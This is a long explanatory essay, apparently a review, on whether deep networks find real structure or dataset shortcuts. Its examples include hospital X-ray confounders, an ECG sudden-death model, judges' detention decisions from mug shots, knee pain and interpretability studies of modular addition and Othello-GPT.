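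The Mount Sinai model's shortcuts were useful because the hospital variables did predict fractures. On their own, these variables scored 0.89, and adding the image did not improve the score. Badgeley and colleagues say that a fully automatic system could benefit from such information, even if nobody knew the system was using it. But if the score already reflects the patient's age and recent fall, a doctor who combines it with what she knows about the patient counts the same evidence twice. In a simulation, treating the image score and the patient data as independent gave an AUC of 0.84, while a model that accounted for their overlap scored 0.86.

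### Beer, beans and knees

Hill, Koback and Schilling (2024) chose outcomes that nobody should be able to read from an X-ray. They trained a network on knee X-rays from the Osteoarthritis Initiative, a large American study of people with or at risk of arthritis, to predict whether patients avoided refried beans or beer. The AUC was 0.63 for beans and 0.73 for beer. Popular Science's *AI thought knee X-rays could tell if you drink beer* quotes the researchers as ruling out chance as the explanation.

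They attributed the predictions to confounders such as differences between clinics and X-ray machines. Koback, Hill and colleagues (2024) found in *Algorithmic shortcutting in medical image analysis* that a network could identify the clinic from a knee X-ray more than 95% of the time. Diets vary across the country, so knowing the clinic gives some information about who eats beans. Beer drinking may be easier to predict because men drink more beer on average and tend to have larger knees.

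Dartmouth Health, where the researchers work, says that removing the confounders helped only slightly, because the models used other hidden patterns instead. One model could learn the year an X-ray was taken.

The knee study shows how easily a network can find a predictive pattern that would mislead anyone who took it literally. The researchers already knew that the claim about beans was absurd. But when a network finds a new sign of heart disease, for example, nobody knows beforehand whether the heart's electrical activity really contains it. Researchers have to trace where the pattern comes from, as Hill and colleagues tried to do.

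### Faces and sexual orientation

A pattern is harder to trace if nobody has recorded the possible confounders. In 2018 Yilun Wang and Michal Kosinski of Stanford University reported that a model using a deep network could predict sexual orientation from photographs on an American dating site. Given one photograph of a gay man and one of a straight man, it picked out the gay man 81% of the time. For women the figure was 71%. People scored 61% and 54% on the same task. Wang and Kosinski thought the model used grooming and expression but also face shape, and they connected face shape to a theory that hormones before birth influence sexual orientation.

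Blaise Agüera y Arcas, Alexander Todorov and Margaret Mitchell answered that differences in grooming and photography could explain the result. They surveyed 8,000 Americans and found, for example, that straight women were more likely than lesbians to wear eyeshadow. They used this to guess which of two women, one straight and one lesbian, was straight. Picking the one who wore eyeshadow, or picking at random if both or neither did, was right 63% of the time. Adding six more yes-or-no questions, about things like hair length and glasses, raised this to 70%. They also argued that gay and straight people tended to hold the camera at different angles, which changes how the shape of a face appears.

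The survey questions did almost as well for women as the network had done with one photograph. As with the equally accurate credit models, this doesn't prove that the questions and the network used the same pattern. John Leuner tested the idea more directly in a 2019 replication with 20,910 new dating photographs. His deep network was 68% accurate for men and 77% for women. Another model, given only heavily blurred faces, still reached 63% and 72%, so things like brightness and colour held much of the information. Deliberate changes to people's makeup, glasses, facial hair and head angle did not alter the models' predictions, which counts against some of the critics' suggestions. Leuner left open how much the shape of the face mattered.

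So the pattern held in new photographs, but these also came from dating sites, where people choose how they want to look. The critics showed that grooming and photography are a plausible explanation, so the evidence for a biological trait in the face is weak, although they did not rule out that facial shape contributes.

### Would a readable model have exposed the X-ray problem?

Rudin's example of a network that picked up on the word "portable" comes from a study by Zech and colleagues. The study supports her claim that even an explainable model would have exposed the problem, because the researchers noticed it with the help of a post hoc method.

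Their first clue was that the networks performed poorly at other hospitals. They then planned experiments on whether a network could recognise the hospital and department an X-ray came from. They also mapped the image regions that most influenced a network's prediction, much as DeGrave's team later did. In his blog post, Zech describes an X-ray that the network ranked among the 2.5% most likely to show pneumonia. The map gave negative values to two of the most suspicious areas of the lung, and the network's strongest evidence for pneumonia came from the lower edges of the image. In other images, the network gave positive weight to the word "PORTABLE". Technicians bring portable machines to patients too ill to leave their beds, so the word is a sign of serious illness.

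The maps had limits, though. A network had already separated the two departments at Mount Sinai perfectly, but the researchers didn't realise that the emergency department's scanners stored images with black and white reversed until they looked through the images themselves. The NIH data also didn't record which X-rays were portable, so Zech could not measure how strongly the label was associated with disease.

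A saliency map can also mislead people about a network that uses a shortcut. In Rudin's example, the maps explaining "Siberian husky" and "transverse flute" for the same picture of a dog look essentially the same. They show which parts of the picture the network uses but not how it uses them. *Artificial stupidity or logimorphism?*, a 2026 paper on the language people use about AI, points out that the predictions about refried beans also came with saliency maps. Janizek warns that a model may seem to behave well if people check only a handful of X-rays.

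An interpretable model that matches parts of pictures, like those from Rudin's team, would probably have made any reliance on the word "portable" obvious. If it had matched the label in one X-ray to the label in another, anyone could have seen that this was not a sign of pneumonia. But it might not have exposed subtler signs of which hospital took the X-ray. Most regions of an NIH X-ray were enough to identify where it came from, presumably including parts of the lungs. The model could match two patches of lung because they came from the same scanner, while a doctor assumed that it had matched them because the tissue was similar.

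### Asthma and pneumonia

In the 1990s, a readable model exposed a dangerous pattern in hospital records. Researchers wanted to predict which pneumonia patients were likely to die, so that hospitals could treat low-risk patients at home. *Intelligible Models for HealthCare*, a 2015 paper by Rich Caruana and colleagues, reports that a neural network did best, with an AUC of 0.86 compared with 0.77 for logistic regression. But a program that learned readable rules from the same data produced a rule that asthma *lowered* a patient's risk of dying.

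The rule was true of the patients in the records. Hospitals usually sent people with both asthma and pneumonia straight to intensive care, and the care they got there made them less likely to die than other patients. If a hospital had used the rule to send people with asthma and pneumonia home, they would have lost the care that lowered their risk.

The researchers knew about the asthma rule only because it appeared in the readable program. They realised that the neural network had probably learned the same rule from the data, and they worried that it might contain others that nobody would discover. They decided not to use the network on patients.

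Caruana and colleagues later trained a generalized additive model on these records and matched the network's AUC of about 0.86. The model also learned the misleading rule about asthma, but asthma had its own term, so an expert could see the problem and remove or change the term.

Testing the model at another hospital might not have caught this, because any hospital that gave asthma patients the same intensive care would probably have shown the same pattern. Zech and colleagues raise a similar worry about pneumothorax, or collapsed lung, which doctors treat by inserting a tube into the chest. A network could learn to recognise the tube and perform well at many hospitals, then miss emergency department patients who hadn't yet received one.

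The asthma rule was easy to spot because asthma was a named column in the data and doctors knew that it should make pneumonia more dangerous. A misleading pattern in raw pixels has no name, and people are less likely to notice a false rule about something they have never studied.

### How common are shortcuts now?

These cases don't show what share of black boxes use shortcuts, because researchers published them after looking for a problem and finding one. DeGrave's team suspected confounding before they began, and Hill's team chose outcomes that a model could hardly predict without a shortcut. Estimating the share would require testing a representative sample of models.

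Many of the best-known cases are also old. *Who Is the Surgeon Now*, a March 2026 review of AI in orthopaedics, calls shortcuts the most important warning in the evidence, but its main example is the hip-fracture study from 2019. Since then, larger training sets and higher-resolution images may have made signs of disease easier to learn, as they perhaps did for Gale's network, but they could do the same for signs of the scanner.

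*Promises and limitations of deep learning for predicting knee osteoarthritis progression*, a systematic review from August 2026, reports that only nine of the studies it covers, or 27%, tested their models on independent data. Eight of those nine used the same second dataset. Five other studies claimed external validation but had only held out one clinic from the Osteoarthritis Initiative, the collection from which Hill's network predicted who avoided refried beans. All of the Initiative's clinics used the same procedures. The models that were tested on independent data consistently had lower AUCs there. Shortcuts could easily have gone undetected in most of these studies, but the review doesn't show how many models relied on them.

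Medical researchers increasingly start from a *foundation model*, a large network trained on a huge collection of data and then adapted to particular tasks. Cajas, Marzullo and colleagues (2026) warn in *SHORTKIT-ML* that a shortcut in such a model can spread to the tasks people build on it. Their software looks for signs of shortcuts in the lists of numbers these models use to represent images.

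There is evidence that foundation models pick up the information they would need to rely on accidents of the data. Edwin de Jong, Eric Marcus and Jonas Teuwen reported in 2025 that all ten of the models they tested on microscope images of tissue strongly represented the medical centre an image came from. Biological features, such as cancer type, outweighed the features of the centre in only one model, and only slightly.

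A model can represent which hospital an image came from without relying on that information to make predictions. In Zech's experiment, a network trained on data with equal rates of pneumonia across hospitals did about as well in Indiana as at the hospitals that supplied its data, although the images still contained clues to where they came from. Whether a foundation model's information about hospitals becomes a shortcut therefore depends partly on whether the disease is more common at some hospitals than at others in the smaller dataset people use to adapt the model.

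## What is the best evidence that networks find structure people had missed?

A strong case for deep networks needs a pattern that experts did not know about and that still predicts well on data from elsewhere. Ideally, people could also work out what the pattern is. The three studies that come closest are on sudden cardiac death, judges' decisions to jail defendants, and knee pain. They are not fully independent, since the economist Sendhil Mullainathan worked on all three and the physician Ziad Obermeyer on two.

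### Who needs a defibrillator?

An implanted defibrillator can stop many of the abnormal heart rhythms that cause sudden cardiac death, but doctors have trouble telling who needs one. They rely mainly on the left ventricular ejection fraction (LVEF), an ultrasound measure of how much blood the heart's main pumping chamber pushes out with each beat. Scientific American's *AI found a hidden heart-risk signal in 100-year-old ECG technology* reports that many people who die suddenly never had the ultrasound or had a normal result. Most defibrillators that doctors implant because of the test never fire.

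Obermeyer, Mullainathan and colleagues trained a 64-layer network of a standard type to predict sudden cardiac death from a routine electrocardiogram (ECG). Their paper, published in Nature in June 2026, used 441,614 ten-second tracings from about 188,000 patients in one region of Sweden, linked to death certificates. Obermeyer told Scientific American that the network was an ordinary "workhorse" and that the data were the interesting part.

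Patient Care Online's *Artificial Intelligence ECG Model Identifies Patients at Higher Risk* (2026) gives the main results from 119,541 tracings of 35,885 patients under 80. The network predicted sudden cardiac death within a year with an AUC of 0.872. The table compares the group the network rated riskiest with patients with low LVEF.

| | Network's riskiest group | Patients with reduced LVEF |
|---|---|---|
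| Share of the sample | 2.2% | 1.9% |
| Yearly rate of sudden cardiac death | 7.0% | 4.6% |

The two groups overlap little. Only 13.9% of the network's riskiest group had a known low LVEF. Even among patients with a normal ultrasound result, the network picked out a group with a yearly rate of 6.4%.

These figures don't mean that the network can predict most sudden deaths. About 93% of its highest-risk group did not die suddenly within the year. An earlier version flagged 20% of the tracings that came before a sudden death, compared with 18% for low LVEF. The network's main contribution was to identify people at risk whom the ultrasound test had missed.

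### Locked data and other countries

The figures for the earlier version come from the *Peer Review File*, in which Nature published the referees' reports and the team's replies. At that stage, the researchers had trained the network on 30% of the Swedish data and tested it on another 30%. They had not used the remaining 40%, which they called the lockbox. They proposed to retrain the network on the first 60%, make no further changes, and then test it on the lockbox.

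Researchers who try many versions of a model on the same test data may choose one that does well on those data by luck. If that had happened here, the model should have performed worse on the locked data.

| | During review | Published |
|---|---|---|
| AUC for sudden cardiac death, Sweden | 0.837 | 0.872 |
| AUC for dangerous heart rhythms, United States | 0.792 | 0.822 |
| AUC for cardiac arrest from such rhythms, Taiwan | 0.769 | 0.767 |
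| Yearly rate of sudden death in the riskiest Swedish group | 6.1% | 7.0% |

The Swedish AUC rose, probably because the new training set was twice as large, although the test patients were also different.

In the American data, from a health system in San Diego, the riskiest 2.2% of tracings had a 29.1% yearly rate of dangerous rhythms, compared with 3.8% for all tracings. The Taiwanese test was much smaller, with 96 tracings from people who later had a cardiac arrest and about 4,000 from other patients. The team excluded tracings from this test if they were taken in the two days before an arrest, because the network might simply have recognised an emergency already under way.

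The network was poor at predicting deaths that did not come from a dangerous rhythm, with an AUC of 0.585, close to guessing. This suggests that it did not score well just by recognising generally frail people, who die of many causes.

### What the referees doubted

One referee objected that the three datasets measured different things. The Swedish outcome was sudden death on a death certificate, the American one was a recorded rhythm, and the Taiwanese patients had all come to an emergency department. The referee suggested moving the foreign results to a supplement or removing them. The team kept them but added warnings, and argued that because no definition of sudden cardiac death is perfect, it was useful that the network could predict several versions.

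This is a reasonable defence, but it means AUCs from different countries aren't directly comparable. The referee also noticed that the network predicted dangerous rhythms better in the United States than in Sweden, where it had trained. The team gave two explanations. Predicted risk varied much more among the American patients, which makes them easier to rank. American hospitals also have financial reasons to record these rhythms, so their records are more likely to confirm a correct prediction.

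The Swedish cut-off for "high risk" did not transfer well either. It flagged 22.6% of the American tracings instead of 1.8%. The network could rank American patients by risk, but a hospital there would have to decide how many to follow up.

Another referee worried that more of the Swedish patients with the highest scores might be dying of something a defibrillator could not prevent, because recorded dangerous rhythms made up a smaller share of their bad outcomes. The team replied that a patient who dies suddenly at home leaves no rhythm recording. In a simulation, the same pattern appeared when doctors tested the riskiest tenth of patients about 10% less often than other patients. The paper now mentions both possibilities.

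Better recordings could help settle this. According to HCPLive's *New AI Tool May Effectively Predict Sudden Cardiac Arrest Risk* (2026), the next phase of the study will offer people with high-risk tracings a patch that monitors the heart continuously.

The published study also found that high-risk patients who already had defibrillators were 54.4% less likely to die than expected. This fits the idea that the network detects a risk of dangerous heart rhythms. But doctors had chosen who got the devices, so only a randomised trial can show whether implanting them in these patients saves lives.

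One referee was disappointed that the team had not released the network's weights, which makes the study hard to reproduce. The researchers said they wanted to release them but were unsure how European privacy law would apply. They have published their code, and the Taiwanese data are open to other researchers.

### Drawing a riskier heartbeat

A good score in three countries suggests that the network found something real, but not what it found. A saliency map would show only where to look, so the team built a second network to draw the difference. The podcast Code & Cure identifies it as a *variational autoencoder*, a network that compresses each input into a short list of numbers and learns to rebuild a realistic input from such a list. The procedure, called *generative morphing*, works roughly like this:

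1. Take a real tracing from a low-risk patient and compress it into a list of numbers.
2. Find the small change to those numbers that would most increase the risk predicted by the original network.
3. Make that change and rebuild the tracing.
4. Repeat until the predicted risk is high.

In symbols, if z is the list, G(z) the rebuilt tracing and m the predicted risk, each step replaces z with

z + η ∇m(G(z)),

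where the gradient ∇ points in the direction that raises the risk fastest and η is a small step size.

The rebuilding step is essential because the autoencoder keeps each version close to the heartbeats in its training data, so the series looks like a healthy tracing gradually turning into a dangerous one. If the team had changed the voltages directly, they might have produced an adversarial example, with a high predicted risk but no difference a cardiologist could recognise.

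Many of the changes were already familiar to cardiologists, such as a shift in the heart's electrical axis, the overall direction in which the signal travels. Another had never appeared in the medical literature. It occurred in aVL, one of the 12 angles, called leads, from which an ECG records the heart. The end of the R wave, the tall spike in each heartbeat, became slurred, so the line came down from the peak less sharply.

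### How much of the pattern is the slurring?

The morphs show what raises the network's predicted risk, so the team also had to check the slurring against real patients' outcomes. They measured slurring by the *first difference*, the change in voltage from one reading to the next, which is smaller when the fall is slurred than when it is steep.

A referee pointed out that the new shape resembled the effects of a known fault in how the heart conducts electricity, which also shifts the electrical axis. Slurring in aVL still predicted sudden death after the team adjusted for the axis and other standard measurements. The link was about as strong as the one for the axis. A related measure in that lead, how quickly the slope changes, did not clearly predict sudden death.

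The slurring on its own predicts much less than the network does. The review file gives these results for Sweden, where about 0.5% of tracings came before a sudden death within a year:

| Basis for prediction | AUC | Yearly rate of sudden death in the riskiest 1.8% |
|---|---|---|
| Network using all 12 leads | 0.84 | 6.1% |
| Network using only lead aVL | 0.79 | 3.0% |
| First difference in lead aVL | 0.58 | 1.4% |

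The team presents the slurring as a clue to what is happening in the heart, not as a replacement for the network. They also call the first difference only a rough measure of the shape in the morphs. Most of what the network uses is still unidentified.

One referee was surprised that a single lead should matter so much, and further tests showed that it didn't. Networks trained on any single lead had AUCs between 0.78 and 0.82. People had noticed the change most easily in aVL, but the information was spread across the whole recording. The researchers took this as a sign of some process throughout the heart muscle.

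That process may be fibrosis, a kind of scarring that can interfere with electrical signals. MRI scans of some of the high-risk patients showed subtle, widespread fibrosis. Obermeyer told Scientific American that the link is preliminary and that biopsies have yet to confirm it. The team had also agreed to a referee's request to label the idea as speculative.

Changxin Lai, a biomedical engineer who reviewed the paper, said that the team had extracted new knowledge from a test that cardiologists have studied for more than a century. Sumeet Chugh, a cardiologist who was not involved, said that much more research is needed before doctors use such findings to choose who gets a defibrillator. Both can be right. There is strong evidence that the network's score reflects something real about the heart, because the score held up on locked data and in two other countries. The evidence for the slurring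 is weaker, because the comparison with the electrical axis used only Swedish data.

### Mug shots and judges

Morphing can also help explain human decisions. After an arrest in the United States, a judge decides whether the defendant awaits trial at home or in jail. By law, the decision should depend on the risk that the defendant will flee or be arrested again. In *Machine Learning as a Tool for Hypothesis Generation*, Ludwig and Mullainathan (2024) looked for other influences on judges' decisions in 51,751 cases from Mecklenburg County, North Carolina.

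They trained a network to predict the judge's decision from the defendant's mug shot alone. A second model used the charge, criminal record, age and gender. Combining the two gave an AUC of 0.780, and the mug shot alone gave 0.625. Since guessing gives 0.5, the face accounts for

(0.625 − 0.5) / (0.780 − 0.5) = 44.6%

of the predictable part of the decisions. By another measure, the share of variance explained, it accounts for 27%. Most of the variation was not predictable at all, and the face explained only about 3% of the total. Yet the differences were large in practice. Detention rates differed by 20.4 percentage points between the quarter of defendants with the highest face scores and the quarter with the lowest. The difference between people arrested for violent and nonviolent crimes was only 4.8 points.

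Some of this was already known. Judges jail men more often than women, for example, and gender is easy to see in a photograph. But gender, age, race, skin tone, four traits from psychological research and people's own guesses together explained only 22% of the variation in the network's predictions. Adjusting for all of them barely weakened the link between its predictions and the judges' decisions. When people saw mug shots of two defendants of the same gender, race and approximate age, they correctly guessed which one the judge had jailed only 51.4% of the time, even with practice and a cash reward.

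### Getting people to name the difference

Ludwig and Mullainathan morphed faces towards a higher or lower predicted chance of detention to find out what the network had detected. They used a *generative adversarial network*, in which one network produces faces and another is trained to distinguish them from real photographs. This kept the altered images realistic, as the autoencoder did in the ECG study.

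The researchers asked paid volunteers to interpret the pairs of morphs. People can see almost anything in an ambiguous picture, so the researchers' own descriptions might have come from their imagination. They first tested the method on age, a feature everyone recognises. When the faces differed in predicted age, volunteers picked the older one 97.8% of the time, and 81.5% of their descriptions mentioned age or hair colour.

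The 54 volunteers who saw pairs of faces that differed in predicted detention were at first right about half the time when picking the face with the higher predicted chance. After 30 pairs with feedback, they were right 67% of the time. Nearly 40% of them said the faces differed in how well-groomed the person looked. A separate group of 343 people then rated the real mug shots for grooming. Defendants who looked well-groomed had lower predicted chances of detention, and judges did jail them less often.

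The researchers then trained a new network on pairs of jailed and released defendants with similar grooming, so that grooming could no longer help it predict who was jailed. This time, volunteers named a second feature, a wider or fuller face, which the researchers call "heavy-faced". Judges released heavy-faced defendants more often. The gap in detention rates between the top and bottom quarters was 5.5 percentage points for grooming and 7 for heavy faces. Staff at a public defender's office and a legal aid society had not known about either feature.

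As with the slurring, the features people could name explain only part of the network's predictions. Grooming alone explains about 2.5% of their variation. Morphing can reveal a feature only if the generative model can draw it and people can describe it, so anything outside existing human concepts would stay hidden.

### A fact about judges

The network learned to predict what judges did, so its findings are about judges. They do not show that a tidy or heavy-faced person is less likely to be guilty or to commit another crime. Ludwig and Mullainathan tested whether judges were using faces as a reasonable guide to risk.

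In their data, a one-unit rise in a defendant's predicted risk of rearrest went with a 0.61 rise in the chance of detention, and a one-unit rise in the face score went with a 0.70 rise. If judges responded to faces only because faces reveal risk, a one-unit rise in the face score should go with a rise of 0.70/0.61, or 1.14, in rearrest. Among released defendants, the rise was 0.61, about half that. Nobody can observe what jailed defendants would have done if released, but for risk to explain the whole effect, the link between face score and rearrest would have to be nearly five times as strong among them as among released defendants. The researchers tentatively conclude that judges were making mistakes.

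The face score was somewhat associated with rearrest, though. This may be due more to policing than to the defendants' conduct, because officers who respond to faces as judges do would arrest unkempt people more often for the same behaviour. A court that used the network to estimate risk could therefore repeat officials' reactions to people's appearance.

Money is another possible explanation. The researchers counted people as released if they went free without bail or paid it within three days, so some of the "detained" defendants may have been unable to pay. Poor defendants may also look less well-groomed. The researchers report that the two features do not seem to be just stand-ins for socioeconomic status, drug use or mental health. In an experiment, they also asked volunteers to act as judges and showed them criminal records next to randomly morphed faces. The volunteers were more likely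 to jail the less well-groomed and less heavy-faced versions. This is good evidence that appearance can influence such decisions, although real judges may respond differently.

The results also held in 19,009 cases that the researchers left untouched until the journal accepted the paper, including cases from a later six-month period. But all the cases came from one county, so the study gives weaker evidence than the ECG work that the pattern holds elsewhere.

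### Knee pain that the standard grade misses

Ludwig and Mullainathan cite a 2021 study by Emma Pierson and colleagues as an example of an unexpected finding that nobody has been able to turn into a clear hypothesis. Black patients with arthritis of the knee report more pain than white patients whose X-rays look equally bad. Stress or other conditions outside the knee may make their pain worse, or the X-rays may show damage that the standard grade doesn't count. Doctors developed that grade, which runs from 0 to 4, decades ago in white British populations.

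Pierson's team used 36,369 knee observations from 4,172 people in the Osteoarthritis Initiative. They trained a network to predict the pain score each patient reported from the patient's X-ray, then tested it on 1,295 patients whose images it had not seen. The network explained 16% of the variation in pain, compared with 10% for the standard grade.

The team then compared patients with equally severe arthritis, using either the standard grade or the network's prediction as the measure of severity. The table shows how much of the difference in pain remained, on a scale of 0 to 100:

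| Groups compared | No adjustment | Same standard grade | Same network score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black patients and others | 10.6 | 9.7 | 6.1 |
| Lower and higher incomes | 4.2 | 3.5 | 2.9 |
| Without and with a college degree | 5.3 | 4.9 | 3.7 |

The standard grade accounted for 9% of the racial gap in pain, while the network's score accounted for 43%. Pierson and colleagues concluded that much of the unexplained pain comes from something inside the knee.

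If the network recognised a patient's race from the X-ray and predicted more pain for Black patients, adjusting for its score would also shrink the racial gap, but without revealing anything about knees. The researchers found that the score predicted pain within each racial group, so it cannot have reflected race alone. It also predicted who would be in severe pain at later visits, even among patients with equal pain at the start. But neither result rules out that recognising race accounted for part of the 43%.

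In another, more helpful experiment, they retrained the network without any Black patients, so it could not learn that Black patients report more pain. Its score still accounted for about 20% of the racial gap in pain, 2.3 times as much as the standard grade did. That 20% is hard to explain as a racial shortcut. Networks trained on equally large but diverse groups accounted for an average of 4.9 times as much as the standard grade. The additional share could come from signs of damage that are more common in Black patients, as the researchers believe, or partly from recognising race.

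All the X-rays came from the collection in which a later network could identify the clinic more than 95% of the time. Pierson's team found no evidence that their score depended on a single clinic or on marks in the images, but said the score still needed testing in independent populations.

The researchers also could not say which features of the knee the network used. They made a heat map by covering one part of an X-ray at a time and measuring how much the prediction changed, but this showed only where the network found information. Features that radiologists already grade explained 73% of the variation in the network's score. Any unknown sign of damage must be mostly in the remaining 27%, which also includes the network's errors. The study gives good reason to search for such a sign, but surgeons do not yet know what to look for on an X-ray.

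### Noisy outcomes and raw signals

Of the three studies, the ECG study is the hardest to reconcile with Rudin's view. Sudden death is a noisy outcome, and Rudin says that complex networks can't make progress on many noisy problems. Yet the network found a riskier group than the standard ultrasound test did, and most of the people in it were ones that test had not flagged. So we can't conclude that a deep network has nothing to add just because the outcome is noisy.

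The result is compatible with a narrower version of Rudin's claim, limited to noisy outcomes in tables of meaningful features, because the network receives an ECG as thousands of raw voltage readings. Mug shots and knee X-rays are also raw signals with noisy outcomes, and in both cases the network explained more than the features people had already defined did.

Noise favours simple models mainly when a dataset is small. The ECG network had hundreds of thousands of tracings, and its AUC rose after the team doubled the training set. This suggests that a shortage of data, and not only the randomness of sudden death, had limited its performance.

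Rudin could reply that the comparison was unfair, because LVEF is a single measurement from a different test. An interpretable model built from many measurements of the same ECGs might have come closer to the network's performance, but it could not have included the slurring in aVL before anyone knew to measure it.

The ECG study is strong evidence for using deep networks on raw signals, but it did not test whether the network had to be a black box. An interpretable network like those Rudin's team built for images might have found the slurring by comparing new heartbeats with stored ones, even if no one had defined slurring as a variable in advance.

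## Does looking inside a network show that it has learned real structure?

The ECG researchers studied their network from outside, by morphing heartbeats and watching the predicted risk change. Researchers can also examine the calculations a network uses to turn its input into its output. If those calculations match the process that produced the data, the network's success is probably not an accident of the dataset. For example, one network could predict the ten-switch light by tracking whether the number of raised switches is odd or even, while another could store the combinations in its training data. Both would predict those combinations correctly, but only the first would be reliable on new ones.

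### Probing and intervention

Each layer of a network turns the numbers it receives into new numbers, called *activations*, and passes them on. In *probing*, researchers train a second, much smaller model to predict a quantity from the activations. For example, they could record an X-ray network's activations for many patients and train a probe to predict each patient's age. If the probe does well on new patients, the activations contain information about age.

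The network may not use that information, though. A car's speedometer shows its speed, but pushing the needle down won't slow the car. A flexible probe may also do much of the calculation itself, using raw information that the network merely passed along. Researchers therefore often try the same kind of probe on an untrained network for comparison.

*Intervention* tests whether the network uses the information a probe finds. Researchers change the activations until the probe predicts, for example, an older age, then let the network finish its calculation. If the output changes as it would for an older patient, the network was probably using the information about age. This is stronger evidence than probing, because changing information the network doesn't use would leave the output the same.

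### Addition on a clock

The clearest success comes from networks that learned to add. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained small transformers, the type of network behind most chatbots, on addition modulo 113, which works like adding hours on a clock numbered 0 to 112. They used 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs of numbers for training. The main network soon got all of these right but did badly on the rest. After about 10,000 passes through the data, its accuracy on the unseen pairs rose to nearly 100%. Researchers call this kind of late improvement *grokking*.

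Nanda and colleagues worked out how the network did it. The method is easier to follow on an ordinary 12-hour clock, where 9 + 5 = 2:

1. Turn each number into a position on the dial. Each hour is 30°, so 9 is at 270° and 5 is at 150°. The network stores a position as a cosine and a sine, which are 0 and −1 for 9, and −0.87 and 0.5 for 5.
2. Combine the positions using two identities from school trigonometry:

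   cos(a + b) = cos a cos b − sin a sin b = 0 × (−0.87) − (−1) × 0.5 = 0.5

   sin(a + b) = sin a cos b + cos a sin b = (−1) × (−0.87) + 0 × 0.5 = 0.87

These are the cosine and sine of 60°, the angle of 2 o'clock.
3. Give every possible answer c the score cos(a + b − c), and choose the answer with the highest score. Here the answer 2 scores 1, its neighbours 1 and 3 score 0.87, and 8, on the opposite side of the dial, scores −1.

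On a clock with 113 hours, the closest wrong answers would score 0.998 and the right answer 1, so a small error could change which answer scored highest. The network therefore used five dials. Adding 1 to a number moves it 14/113 of a turn on the first dial, and 35/113, 41/113, 42/113 and 52/113 on the others. The right answer scores 1 on every dial, while a wrong answer that scores close to 1 on one dial usually scores much lower on others. If all five counted equally, the right answer would score 5 in total and the next number up about −2.

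This explains why the network can do sums that were not in its training data. It can learn where 9 belongs on each dial from sums such as 9 + 20, and where 5 belongs from sums such as 31 + 5. The identities hold for every pair of numbers, so the network can then add 9 and 5 correctly without having trained on that sum.

Nanda and colleagues also tested their explanation by altering the network's output. Its performance fell to chance when they removed the five dials' contribution, but improved when they kept that contribution and removed almost everything else, with loss falling by 70%. They also found that the dials had formed gradually, mostly between passes 1,400 and 9,400, while accuracy on unseen pairs was still low, so a held-out test during that period would have given little sign that the network was learning the right method.

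This is about as good as evidence of real structure gets, because addition modulo 113 does wrap around in a circle. But the task was tiny and free of noise, the researchers already understood the mathematics, and the analysis took a lot of manual work. The data also don't fully determine which method a network learns. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) describes earlier work in which different training settings led to different mechanisms. However, *A Mechanistic Study of Algorithmic Generalization in Diffusion Models on Modular Arithmetic* (2026) reports the same trigonometric method in an image-generating network that learned to add numbers shown as pictures.

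### A board the network never saw

In the board game Othello, players take turns placing black and white discs on an 8 × 8 grid. Every move must trap at least one of the opponent's discs in a line between two of the player's own, and the trapped discs change colour. In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained a transformer called Othello-GPT on 20 million games of random legal moves. Each game was a list of squares, such as C5, with no description of the board or the rules. The network's first choice for the next move was illegal 0.01% of the time, compared with 93% before training.

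To check whether the model had memorised games, the researchers trained another copy without the quarter of all possible games that open with C5. That copy's error rate was still only 0.02%.

They then used probes to predict from the network's activations whether each square was empty, black or white. A simple probe, which could only take weighted sums of the activations, was wrong about at least 20% of squares. A more flexible probe was wrong about as few as 1.7%, compared with about 26% on an untrained network.

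*Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg, 2023) found that the simple probe had failed because it was trained to identify disc colour. The network tracks whether a disc belongs to the player about to move or to the opponent, so black discs switch category every turn. When the researchers used those categories, the probe's best accuracy rose from 75% to 99.6%. A probe can therefore miss information that a network has if researchers use different categories from the network's.

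The interventions suggest that the network uses its record of the board. Li and colleagues changed the activations so that the probe read one square differently, then compared the network's preferred moves with the legal moves on the altered board. Over 1,000 cases, the network averaged 0.12 errors per board, compared with 2.68 if its moves had stayed the same. On 1,000 boards that no legal game can reach, it averaged 0.06 errors instead of 2.59. This second result is especially strong evidence because the training games could not have included those boards.

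A one-layer network studied in *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers* (2023) shows why this step is necessary. It made legal moves about 95% of the time, and a probe could read the board from its single layer about as well as from the first layer of larger networks. But when the researchers changed the network's internal representation of the board, its moves did not change to match. Probing alone would have suggested that this network used the board too.

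In *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, Yuan and Søgaard (2025) trained seven language models on Othello and reported up to 99% accuracy in matching the models' internal features to the board. They call this considerably stronger evidence than earlier studies provided.

A network that keeps a record of the board may not work it out by anything like the rules of Othello. *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (2025) builds on work by Lin and colleagues, who found that many of the network's units follow separate if-then rules. One such rule is that if a player has just moved to A4, and B4 and C4 are occupied, then B4, C4 and D4 probably belong to that player. This rule applies only to that part of the board, whereas a person would use one rule for trapping discs everywhere. It is also sometimes wrong, and other units then have to correct it.

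The network may not always need to work out the full board to find the legal moves. Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg found that, from about halfway through a game, it sometimes identified the legal moves in an earlier layer than the one where the full board could first be read. This became more common towards the end, when few squares are empty and a move to any of them is likely to be legal. A simpler rule may be enough at that stage.

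Othello-GPT therefore has a record of the board that affects its moves, but much of its calculation may consist of many local rules of thumb. These rules reflect how discs trap one another, so they are not spurious correlations like the orange basketballs. But they are less dependable than the real rules because they could fail in an unusual position that none of them covers.

### Good orbits, bad forces

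Othello-GPT was good at the task it was trained for. Another test for real structure is whether a network can reuse what it has learned. Isaac Newton's theory of gravity predicted where planets would go, and the same laws gave the forces on them. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), including Mullainathan from the ECG study, tested whether a network trained on orbits could also work out the forces.

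They simulated 10 million solar systems and trained a transformer with 109 million weights to predict each planet's next position. On new solar systems, its predictions explained more than 99.99% of the variation in position. Its average squared error one step ahead was about 6,000 times smaller than the error from predicting that the planets stay still.

The researchers then trained it further to predict the force on a planet. By Newton's law, the size of this force is

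F = G m₁m₂/r²,

where m₁ and m₂ are the masses of the planet and its star, r is the distance between them, and G is a constant. Given 1% of the true forces in our own solar system, the network predicted the rest poorly. The researchers also trained it on forces from about 9,000 simulated systems and used a program to search for a formula that fitted its predictions on others. They did this for five samples and got five different formulas. One was proportional to cos(cos(2.19m₁)), and three of the five did not include distance at all. A simple method that received the true masses, positions and velocities led to Newton's law every time.

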